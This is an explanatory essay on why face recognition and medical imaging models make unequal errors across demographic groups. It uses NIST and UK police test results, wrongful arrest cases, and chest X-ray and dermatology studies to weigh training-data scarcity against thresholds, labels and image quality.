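Suppose a network trains on 10,000 people, of whom 20 are Black women. If it places all 20 in one small region of the vector space, it has already separated them from the other 9,980. Spreading them further apart would reduce the loss only slightly, because a small group's errors barely count in a pooled average. The network also has few examples to learn what distinguishes one Black woman from another. When police later use it on Black women it has never seen, their vectors may land in the same small region, so two strangers can get a high similarity score.

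A small amount of crowding can have a large effect, because false matches come from the highest scores between strangers. In an invented example, scores between strangers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, centred on 0.1 in group A and 0.2 in group B. A shared threshold of 0.5 is then four standard deviations above A's average but only three above B's. About 3 in 100,000 pairs of strangers in A are falsely matched, compared with about 135 in 100,000 in B, roughly 43 times as many.

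A search repeats this comparison for everyone in the gallery. If two strangers from a group match with probability $p$, and the gallery contains $n$ people from that group, the chance of at least one false match is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

provided that the comparisons are independent and matches across groups are negligible. With 1,000 people from each group, the chance is 3% for a probe from A and 74% for a probe from B. Raising the shared threshold to 0.6 would bring B down to the original rate for A, but it would also discard some correct matches in both groups.

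*Face Recognition: Too Bias, or Not Too Bias?* (Robinson, Livitz and colleagues, 2020) found this kind of shift in real systems. On a test set balanced by ethnicity and gender, the best threshold differed between groups, and using a single threshold for everyone produced gaps in performance. This is consistent with crowding, but it doesn't show that scarcity in the training data caused the shift.

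### Gender classification, a different task

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known study of bias in face software. It tested three commercial gender classifiers, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. A gender classifier labels the face in a single photograph "male" or "female". It doesn't compare two faces or search a gallery, so the study did not test face matching.

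Buolamwini and Gebru tested the classifiers on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, sorted by sex and skin type. The classifiers got up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women wrong but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In two existing face benchmarks, Buolamwini and Gebru found that about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin. A company that relied on such benchmarks could easily have overlooked the errors on darker-skinned women. But the benchmarks are test sets, so their make-up is weak evidence of what the companies had used for training.

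A year later, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reported in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) that all three companies had released new versions that lowered error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The photographs therefore had not made the gap unavoidable. Microsoft credited both broader training data and an improved classifier, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

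*Gender Shades* is good evidence that companies sold face software without checking how it performed on darker-skinned women. People often cite it in discussions of wrongful arrests, but it tested software that classifies gender, not the kind police use to identify suspects.

### NIST's tests of face matchers

The main historical reference for matching is *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), a NIST study by Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka. They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people, drawn from US government collections that included mugshots and visa applications.

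In one-to-one comparisons, false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, and sometimes more. With good-quality application photographs, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. They were usually higher for women than for men. False negative rates varied much less, typically by a factor below 3.

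Many algorithms from Chinese developers broke this pattern and had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. This is the study's best clue about training data, since developers in China probably had more East Asian faces to train on, but NIST could not check because it had no access to the training sets. A few search algorithms showed no measurable gap in false positives between groups, so a large gap isn't inevitable in a commercial product.

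Higher overall accuracy has not removed the problem. With the best system as of March 2025, the false positive rate for West African women over 65 was 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, reports this figure in its article *Facial recognition technology* (2026), citing the Federation of American Scientists. This ratio compares the two most extreme groups and doesn't show how common the errors are. If the lower rate were one in a million, the higher one would be only 358 in a million.

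### The test of the British police database

The UK's Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs police took of people in custody. Police forces search it with FaceVACS-DBScan ID, a product from the German company Cognitec. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned a test of this product, which the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports.

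The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, used photographs of 401 people recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. It searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 images, mostly real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 images of each sex from each of three ethnic groups. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches with the person's picture in the gallery and 3,914 without it.

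When the person was in the gallery, the software ranked the right picture first in all but three searches. This near-perfect result assumes that no threshold applies, in which case every search for an absent person would also return a list of innocent people. Thresholds reduce that problem, at a cost:

| Threshold | Correct matches, all | False positives, White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
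| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.90 the false positives disappear, including the innocent Black women whom the software listed too often at 0.80. But correct matches fall to 98% for Asian, 91% for White and 87% for Black subjects, so the software now too often misses Black people who are in the gallery, especially men (83% correct matches).

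The apparent size of the inequality also depends on the threshold. When the threshold is lowered from 0.80 to 0.70, the ratio of Black to White false positive rates falls from well over 100 to about 4, while the difference between them grows from 5 percentage points to 39. The ratio at 0.80 is imprecise because the White rate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04%, as would happen if all the false positives came from a single person's photographs. The rate for Black women, 9.9% with a standard error of 2.6%, is much more reliable, and the laboratory found the gaps by ethnicity at 0.80 statistically significant.

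These results come from photographs that were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas police often have a still from a security camera. The laboratory notes that scores change with image quality and that police may need to adjust the threshold accordingly.

The test covered Cognitec's finished product, not the faces its network was trained on. It shows that the product performed unequally under known conditions, but the error rates don't show whether Black women were scarce in the training set.

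### What happens when researchers change the training faces

Some of the strongest evidence that training data isn't the only cause of unequal accuracy comes from 2012, when *Face Recognition Performance* (Klare, Burge and colleagues) compared six algorithms on groups defined by sex, race and age. Two of the six compared faces using fixed rules and had no training set that could be skewed. They were still less accurate on women, Black people and adults under 30, as were the commercial algorithms. But when the researchers trained another algorithm on one racial or age group at a time, its accuracy on that group improved, so training data also mattered, at least for the methods of the time.

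Mei Wang and Weihong Deng tested the mix of races in modern networks, in *Mitigating Bias in Face Recognition Using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They built one training set of about 2 million images whose racial make-up roughly followed that of the world population, and another of 1.3 million images with about 7,000 people from each of four groups. They then tested whether the resulting models could tell if two photographs showed the same person. These are the results for one standard method:

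| Training set | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World proportions | 97.4% | 95.7% | 94.6% | 93.9% |
| Equal numbers | 96.2% | 94.7% | 93.7% | 94.0% |

When the training set had equal numbers from each group, the accuracy gap between Caucasian and African faces shrank from 3.5 percentage points to 2.2. Nearly all of the change came from lower accuracy on Caucasian faces, and accuracy on African faces barely changed. The balanced set was also smaller, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balance. Wang and Deng concluded that balance was not enough and developed a training method that adjusts how strongly the network separates faces in each group.

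In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) found that a model trained only on African faces had more even accuracy across the four groups than a model trained on a balanced set. Training sets with extra African faces also did better than sets with equal numbers from each group. The mix of training data clearly changed the result, but these findings count against balance as a rule.

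In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020), Vítor Albiero, Kai Zhang and Kevin Bowyer trained 42 models with seven different proportions of men and women, and found that a balanced set did not produce equal accuracy for both sexes. The accuracy gap was smallest when the training set had more images of men, but the models with the smallest gap were not the most accurate for either sex. A developer who chooses a model only for its small gap could therefore end up with one that is less accurate for women.

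More recent work supports a modest role for balance. In *Toward Fairer Face Recognition Datasets*, Fournier-Montgieux, Soumm and colleagues (2024) generated artificial faces for training and found that balancing them by demographic attributes reduced unfairness. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Sukthanker and colleagues (2023) kept the training data the same and varied the network's design and training settings. These choices affected the size of the gaps, and an automated search found designs that were both more accurate and fairer.

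These results don't apply directly to a police search. Police apply one threshold to everybody, but the usual scoring procedure for the test that Wang and Deng used picks the best threshold for each racial group separately. This hides much of the crowding problem, because when strangers in a group all score as too similar, that group gets a higher threshold. A retraining experiment that measured false positives at a shared threshold in a large gallery would be better evidence about wrongful matches than any of these accuracy figures.

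### Lighting, image quality and the gallery

Lighting can also make strangers look alike. In *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2023), Wu, Albiero and colleagues found a large difference in brightness between images of African-American and Caucasian faces, even in photos taken under controlled conditions. False matches between strangers were more common when both pictures were underexposed or both were overexposed. Such pictures lose the detail that separates one face from another. Better cameras and exposure settings would help, but more training data might not.

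The British test suggests that lighting isn't the whole explanation. At 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. If poor exposure of dark skin were the main cause, both rates should be high. The idea that women's faces generally look more alike doesn't fit well either, because the rate for Asian women (3.0%) was no higher than for Asian men (5.3%). A shortage of Black women in the training data would fit these numbers, but differences in hair or make-up might too, and the test can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

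Face searches depend on the quality of both the image being searched and the stored images it is compared with. Futurescot's *Poor quality custody images risks facial recognition technology in Scotland* reports the Scottish biometrics watchdog's warning that custody photographs were of insufficient quality. This can weaken searches across the UK because all forces share the database. If one group's pictures are systematically worse, the system could make more errors on that group even if the network has no fault.

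The make-up of the gallery can also cause unequal errors. It did not in the British test, because the laboratory had balanced the gallery by sex and ethnicity, but it could matter a great deal in a real police database. Suppose the network has the same false match rate for every group, one per million comparisons. If the gallery contains 2 million people from one group and 200,000 from another, the formula above gives a false positive rate of 86% for probes from the larger group and 18% for probes from the smaller.

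For someone whose photograph is in the gallery, the risk of a false match depends mainly on how often police search for people who look similar. If police run $m$ searches with probes from that person's group, and each has probability $p$ of falsely matching that person, the expected number of false matches to them is about $m \times p$. People in groups that police search for more often therefore face a higher risk, even if $p$ is the same for everyone.

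The National Physical Laboratory examined this by reweighting its probes. With equal numbers of probes from each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false candidates and White men 4%. When the probes were weighted to match arrest figures for England and Wales, the shares were 9% and 29%. The laboratory concluded that the demographics of the probes can matter more than the algorithm's bias. That holds for this comparison, but Black women account for only about 1% of the arrests in those figures, so they were still heavily over-represented among the false candidates. Part of the excess comes from the test gallery, which was one-sixth Black women.

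Police choices about whom to scan can also be unequal. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026) cites Guardian figures on checks in which an officer photographs someone with a phone and searches for the face. In 2025, people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people South Wales officers scanned this way, compared with about 7% of the area's population and 11% of its arrests. They were therefore disproportionately exposed to any errors the software makes, though the force scanned only 271 people this way and the figures don't show whether any of the matches were wrong.

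### From a match to an arrest

A match justifies less suspicion when the offender is less likely to be in the gallery. Suppose police search for 1,000 Black women with the British software at a threshold of 0.80, and 500 of them are in the gallery. At the test's rates, about 497 searches find the right person and about 50 return only wrong people, so 9% of the searches with a match are false leads. If only 100 of the women are in the gallery, there are about 99 correct matches and 89 false ones, so nearly half of the leads are false. For White women, the same calculation gives less than 1% in both cases. An officer whose experience is that matches are usually right could be badly wrong about matches for a particular group.

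In the first publicly known American case of a wrongful arrest based on face recognition, the match was a weak lead. After someone stole watches from a Detroit shop in 2018, the Michigan State Police ran a search on a face from the security footage. The candidate list included an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man who had nothing to do with the theft. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which later represented him, he was only the ninth-best match. Detroit police then showed his photograph and five others to a security contractor who had seen only the footage, not the theft itself, and she picked Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home, in front of his family, and held him for about 30 hours.

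The contractor's identification depended on the software's match, so it was not independent evidence. A search of millions of photographs finds the people who most resemble the face in the footage. If police put one of them in a line-up with people they chose by hand, a witness has good reason to pick the lookalike, and the witness's confidence then appears to confirm the software's error. An officer's review of the candidate list by eye has the same problem, because the software has already removed the people who would be easy to rule out.

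In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a face search and a photo line-up. According to her lawsuit, the woman in the security footage was not visibly pregnant. An officer could have noticed this difference by comparing the footage with Woodruff in person. In 2024 Detroit settled with Williams and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a face search alone, or go straight from a search result to a line-up.

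*Arrested by AI*, a January 2025 *Washington Post* investigation by Douglas MacMillan, David Ovalle and Aaron Schaffer, counted eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face matches. It also found 15 police departments that had arrested people after a match without independent evidence linking them to the crime. The total has since grown. CaraComp lists the case of a grandmother who spent six months in jail after a wrong match. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes arrests in Florida in which police treated candidate matches as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. These counts are minimums because they depend on lawsuits and reporters, and a suspect may never learn that police used a face search.

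Most of the people wrongly arrested in the early cases were Black. This could be because the software makes more false matches for Black people, because police searched for Black suspects more often, or because police galleries contained more Black people. Nobody can work out how much each factor contributed, because so few cases are known and there is no record of how many searches police ran for each group. The case files show that ordinary checks, such as confirming an alibi, could have prevented several of these arrests whatever the cause of the match.

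Some critics would object to face recognition even if its error rates were equal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, has long argued that the technology is too dangerous whether or not it is accurate (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*). A perfectly accurate matcher would eliminate wrongful matches but make it easier to track everyone.

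### Britain's choice of threshold

British police knew of the bias more than a year before the public did. According to Wilding and Boffey's December 2025 investigation, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

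According to the council's documents, the share of searches with a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The published figures don't include how many of the lost leads had identified the right person, so it is unclear how much useful information the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed only about 7% of the correct matches. If the same was true of police photographs, most of the lost leads must have been false. But blurred or badly lit probes usually get lower scores even for the right person, so the higher threshold may also have removed many correct matches.

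The Home Office and the council refused to disclose the current threshold, but the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory test gives a correct match rate of over 99% at the setting that police use. In the test, the rate was 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so the police setting is probably about 0.80 or lower. At 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women was 9.9%, and it rose steeply as the threshold fell. The *Summary* describes this only as "a limited set of circumstances".

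The government had not told the data protection regulator about the bias either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office called it disappointing that nobody had mentioned the bias during its regular contacts with the Home Office and the police.

The official defence is that people make the decisions. The *Summary* describes a trained operator reviewing each possible match, then an investigating officer looking for other evidence. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. This is limited reassurance, because it depends on forces recognising and reporting their own mistakes, and it leaves out people whom police questioned but did not arrest.

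The Home Office asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, to examine how these safeguards worked in practice, and it reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage, says some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". RFR is retrospective facial recognition, the search of photographs after an event. Other investigators acted on possible matches without enough further checks. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. Users also uploaded blurred search images and images with several faces.

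These findings undermine the argument that human review makes the bias harmless. They don't show how often human review fails, or whether it fails more often for one group. CaraComp adds that officers didn't always log their searches, which makes such a comparison difficult. It cites the inspectorate's total of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. The 74% doesn't measure how many of the matches were correct.

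The inspectorate has also changed its emphasis. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that in 2025 the inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to run one before closing an investigation. More searches mean more false matches unless the error rate falls or the checks improve. The government has since responded by announcing new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published the week before the inspection report.

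The Home Office has also bought a replacement algorithm, which it planned to try out in police work in early 2026. It says police can use the new software at settings where performance doesn't vary significantly between demographic groups. That variation depends heavily on which settings they choose. Even with the old software, the laboratory found no significant demographic variation in false positives at a setting of 0.85, and the software still found 97.4% of the correct matches in good photographs. In November 2026 the inspectorate still reported that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

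## Medical imaging and the patients missing from its datasets

Medical imaging is easier to study than police face recognition because several hospitals have published large collections of chest X-rays, which researchers can use to retrain models on different mixes of patients. There is less evidence about how biased predictions affect care, because most of these studies test models on archived images and no patient's care depends on the result.

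### Whose images are in the datasets

In *Geographic Distribution of US Cohorts Used to Train Deep Learning Algorithms* (2020), Amit Kaushal, Russ Altman and Curt Langlotz examined where the American patients in published studies of diagnostic imaging models came from. The 56 studies whose patients' locations they could identify included no patients from 34 states, and most used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York. Wider coverage is possible. *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, which cites the 34-state figure, used scans from 44 states to test a program that looks for bleeding in the brain.

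A missing state doesn't necessarily mean a missing kind of patient, since a Boston hospital treats people of many backgrounds. But hospitals also differ in their equipment and in how ill their patients are. The three most widely used American chest X-ray datasets each come from a single hospital, and Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, describe their make-up:

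| Dataset | Hospital | Images | Female | Under 40 | Over 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 371,858 | 48% | 22% | 7% |
| CheXpert | Stanford, California | 223,648 | 41% | 14% | 16% |
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | 112,120 | 44% | 32% | 1% |

The last of these hospitals belongs to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and admits only people with an illness that its researchers are studying. In the Boston data, where the hospital recorded race, 68% of the images are of White patients, 19% of Black patients, 6% of Hispanic patients and 3% of Asian patients. Black patients are therefore not underrepresented there relative to Black people's share of the US population, which is about 13%. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that only 6.3% of the standard frontal images in PadChest,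 a Spanish dataset, were of people under 40.

In dermatology, the main shortage is of images of dark skin. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, a 2026 review, says that dark skin is significantly under-represented in HAM10000 and the ISIC archive, two image collections that many models rely on. Researchers usually describe skin tone with the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest). But *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* points out that the scale's inventor did not design it as a general measure of skin tone, and that later work has questioned how consistently people apply it.

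Audits of medical AI in general, not only imaging, find similar gaps. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (2026) examined 171 studies and found that 95% of the patient groups with a known location came from high-income or upper-middle-income countries, and none from low-income countries. Often, studies do not report enough to show who is missing. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* (2025) reviewed 390 studies of clinical models and found that 84% did not report patients' ethnicity and 31% did not report their gender. In eye medicine, *Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Reporting in Ophthalmology* found that 28 of 37 studies reported the gender of the people used to test a model, but only 7 of the 27 that gave any information about training reported gender for the training data.

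### Retraining with different shares of men and women

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) ran a controlled test of whether such shortages matter. They trained a neural network to detect 14 chest diseases in ChestX-ray14 and set the share of women in the training data at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Each training set had 48,568 images, and the male and female sets contained the same number of cases of each disease, so neither the amount of data nor the frequency of disease could explain a difference in performance. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data and tested the models on men and women separately.

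They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. If $s(x)$ is the model's score for an image, the AUC is the probability that a random image with the disease scores higher than a random image without it:

$$\text{AUC} = P\left(s(x_{\text{ill}}) > s(x_{\text{healthy}})\right)$$

Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and ranking every ill patient above every healthy one gives an AUC of 1. The AUC doesn't depend on any threshold.

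Models trained only on men had a lower AUC on women than models trained only on women, and the reverse held for men. When one sex supplied 25% of the images, the average AUC across all the diseases was still significantly lower for that sex than with a balanced set. Training only on the patient's own sex was not significantly better than training on a balanced set. The pattern was the same on the CheXpert dataset and with two other network designs. Larrazabal and colleagues chart the size of these changes but give no average figure, so the study is better evidence that the sex ratio matters than of how much it matters.

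Replacing half of the women's images with men's to balance the dataset did not measurably reduce accuracy for women. This fits the usual pattern in which a group's first examples reduce error far more than later ones. A developer can therefore balance the sexes without losing accuracy on either, at least for these diseases and at this dataset size.

The published datasets are also less lopsided than the experimental ones. Women account for 44% of ChestX-ray14 and about 40% of CheXpert, and the experiment didn't test any share between 25% and 50%. The experiment shows that leaving women out makes a model worse at diagnosing them, but not that either published dataset has too few women.

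Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023), using one image per patient because some patients had contributed more than a hundred. The sex ratio of the training data again mattered, strongly for some diseases, but it did not explain every gap. For pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse), models tested on ChestX-ray14 did better on men even when they were trained only on images of women. On CheXpert, models did better on women for the same disease.

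One theory was that breast tissue obscures the lungs in women's X-rays. To test this, Weng and colleagues cropped away the lower two fifths of every image, but the gaps remained. They then trained pneumothorax models on one dataset and tested them on the other. A large gap between the sexes appeared only in tests on ChestX-ray14, whichever dataset the models were trained on, so the cause probably lies in that dataset's test images or their labels. *Unsupervised bias discovery in medical image segmentation* (2023) also reported a gap that the training ratio couldn't explain, this time in models that outline the lungs and heart. These models tended to do better on women, even after training only on men.

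The labels are suspect because software generated them by searching the radiologists' reports for mentions of disease. If a report said only that nothing had changed since the previous X-ray, the software could record a patient with a known disease as healthy. Weng and colleagues found signs of many such errors, particularly in ChestX-ray14.

### Ill patients whom the model calls healthy

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained networks on each of the three American datasets and on all three combined. The label "no finding" means that a patient has none of the listed diseases, so a false positive for this label is an ill patient whom the model calls healthy. The researchers called the false positive rate for this label the underdiagnosis rate. If a hospital used such a model to decide whose X-ray a doctor should look at first, the ill patients it calls healthy would wait longer.

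In the Boston data, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often even higher for people who belonged to two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. CheXpert and the combined dataset showed the same pattern for sex and age, the only attributes compared there. In ChestX-ray14, men and people over 80 had the highest rates, although the estimate for people over 80 is based on only 37 images.

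The groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis, in which the model labels a healthy person as ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues inferred that the models were biased towards labelling patients in these groups as healthy, since a model that was just less accurate on their images would make more errors of both kinds.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suspected that latent bias caused this. Doctors underdiagnose some of these groups in other areas of medicine, and the labels come from doctors' reports, so the models may have learned to repeat the doctors' mistakes. A shortage of data doesn't explain it well, because nearly half of the Boston images are of women and the smallest combinations of groups didn't consistently fare worst.

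The choice of error rate also affects which group appears worse off. Among patients the model classified as healthy, men were more likely than women to be ill, and older people were more likely than younger people to be ill. This reverses the pattern for underdiagnosis, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences in how common disease is in each group.

### A healthier group or a neglected one

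Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that this experiment could not show what had caused the gaps. They objected, among other things, that some groups are healthy more often than others. In CheXpert, 7% of White women over 40 have the label "no finding", compared with 15% of White women under 40 and 21% of Black women under 40.

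In an invented example, two groups of 100 patients have X-rays. The disease looks the same in both groups, but 60 patients are ill in group A and 40 in group B.

| The X-ray looks | A, healthy | A, ill | B, healthy | B, ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 24 | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 12 | 18 | 18 | 12 |
| Abnormal | 4 | 36 | 6 | 24 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 |

Suppose the model can identify a patient's group from the image, and classifies a patient as healthy if the probability of health is above 50%. For an ambiguous image, this probability is 12/30 (40%) in A and 18/30 (60%) in B, so the model classifies these patients as ill in A and healthy in B. It misses 6 of the 60 ill patients in A (10%) and 16 of the 40 in B (40%). It also wrongly classifies 16 of the 40 healthy people in A as ill (40%), compared with 6 of the 60 in B (10%). All the labels and probabilities are correct,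 yet group B has more underdiagnosis and less overdiagnosis than A, as in the real data.

An ill person in B is still four times as likely to be missed, which is a serious problem whatever its cause. But collecting more images of B wouldn't help. Requiring a probability of 65% before calling someone in B healthy would give both groups the same error rates.

Bernhardt and colleagues also objected that nobody knew how accurate the labels were. Suppose B is in fact just as ill as A, but doctors overlooked the disease in 6 of its 18 ill patients with ambiguous X-rays. The records would then show 18 healthy and 12 ill people with ambiguous images, as in B's row of the table. A model trained on them would again classify these patients as healthy. It would miss 24 of the 60 people who are really ill (40%), but the test would show 18 misses among 54 recorded cases (33%), because the test labels contain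 the same mistakes. The records alone can't show whether B has less disease or doctors missed more of it.

Faulty test labels can also make a good model look bad. If a model correctly called the 6 overlooked patients ill, those diagnoses would count as overdiagnosis. Bernhardt and colleagues therefore warn that a fair model could show a gap on such data while an unfair one shows none. But this effect can't explain Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' results, because it would produce more overdiagnosis in the neglected group, and they found less. Faulty training labels or a real difference in health could explain those results.

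In *Diagnosis*, a news item in *The Pathologist*, Lee (2022) summarises the reply from Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues. They agreed with several of the points, including those about disease frequency, biased training data and the labelling software, but maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before any clinical use.

The exchange didn't overturn the original observation that, with one threshold for everybody, these models misclassify ill patients as healthy more often in some groups than in others. It also didn't establish why this happens. To find out, researchers would need labels that don't depend on the original reports, such as new readings by several radiologists or the results of later tests.

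### Equal ranking, unequal errors

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models on patients from the Boston and Stanford hospitals, analysing each hospital separately. No model's AUC differed significantly between racial groups at either hospital. When the same threshold was used for all patients, however, the rate of false alarms for a disease differed significantly between groups in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gaps were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease. The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed cases.

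The example above has the same structure. The model ranks ill people above healthy ones equally well in A and B, but the scores in B are shifted towards "healthy", so the same threshold produces different errors in each.

If the models had seen too few Black patients to read their X-rays properly, the AUC for Black patients should be lower. Lotfinia and colleagues also trained some of the underlying networks on racially balanced data, and the pattern persisted. It even appeared when they added only a simple classifier to an untrained network with random weights. These results are fairly strong evidence that scarcity isn't the main cause of the racial gaps in these datasets. They don't rule out the labels as a cause, because Lotfinia and colleagues had to compute the AUC from the same kind of report-based labels.

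They suggest that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already listed problems with separate thresholds. The hospital has to know each patient's group, racial categories have unclear boundaries, and the hospital needs many more thresholds if it accounts for race, sex and age together. William Lotter, whose method Lotfinia and colleagues cite, avoided some of these problems by setting separate thresholds according to the direction in which the X-rays passed through the chest. This reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis without using anyone's race.

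### Skin disease on dark skin

Skin images provide better evidence that the models really are worse at recognising disease in some patients. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a 2025 review, pooled earlier results and found that the AUC was 0.07 lower on darker skin. Because the gap is in the AUC, adjusting the threshold wouldn't remove it. The review attributes the gap to unbalanced training data, which is plausible, but comparing finished models can't prove it.

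The best-known test is *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), by Roxana Daneshjou, Kailas Vodrahalli and colleagues. They assembled 656 photographs of skin conditions on light and dark skin. A laboratory had confirmed each diagnosis from a tissue sample, so the labels did not depend on how well a doctor could judge dark skin by eye. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review, reports that existing models did worse on darker skin and on uncommon diseases. Daneshjou and colleagues found that dermatologists also did worse on these photographs. Dermatologists often label training data, so a dataset can have both too few images of dark skin and less accurate labels for those it has.

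They then took finished models and continued training them on the diverse photographs, a process called fine-tuning, which reduced the gap between light and dark skin. This is the closest equivalent in dermatology to the chest X-ray experiment with men and women, but it changed more than the range of skin tones. The new photographs also had laboratory-confirmed labels and came from the same collection as the test photographs, so the models could adapt to its mix of diseases and its photographic conditions. The result shows that developers can repair much of the gap with suitable images, but these other differences may also have contributed to the improvement.

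Diseases missing from the training data can cause errors for all patients, whatever their skin tone. In an international skin-image competition in 2019, the best entry's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across the diagnoses) was 82.0% on a familiar kind of test set but 58.8% on one closer to ordinary clinical practice. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that diagnoses missing from the training data were particularly difficult. If a disease is more common in people with dark skin, leaving it out of the dataset would hurt them most, even if the dataset had a perfect balance of skin tones.

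### Reading race from a scan

The threshold example assumed that a model could tell which group a patient belongs to. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from images alone, which most radiologists would have thought impossible. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays, even when the researchers tested a model on a different hospital's patients, and 0.81 on mammograms.

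The researchers tried to find out how the networks recognised race. Body mass index predicted race hardly better than chance (AUC 0.55), and so did the patients' diseases (0.61 at most). Age, sex, disease and body size together reached only about 0.65. The networks still recognised race after the researchers had removed the brightest parts of the image, such as bone, or filtered it until radiologists could not tell that it was an X-ray. In most cases, the networks could recognise race from a ninth of the image.

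The ability varies by type of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less accurately, and their race predictions did not generalize well to another hospital. The networks seemed to infer race from other patient characteristics that differ between racial groups.

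A model that can recognise race might use it as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't medically connected to the disease. For example, if one hospital treats sicker patients, a model can lower its loss by recognising that hospital's images and raising all their scores. Race could work the same way if the recorded rate of disease differs between racial groups. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that models "appear to make use of this capability", but their experiments showed that models can recognise race, not that they use it to diagnose disease.

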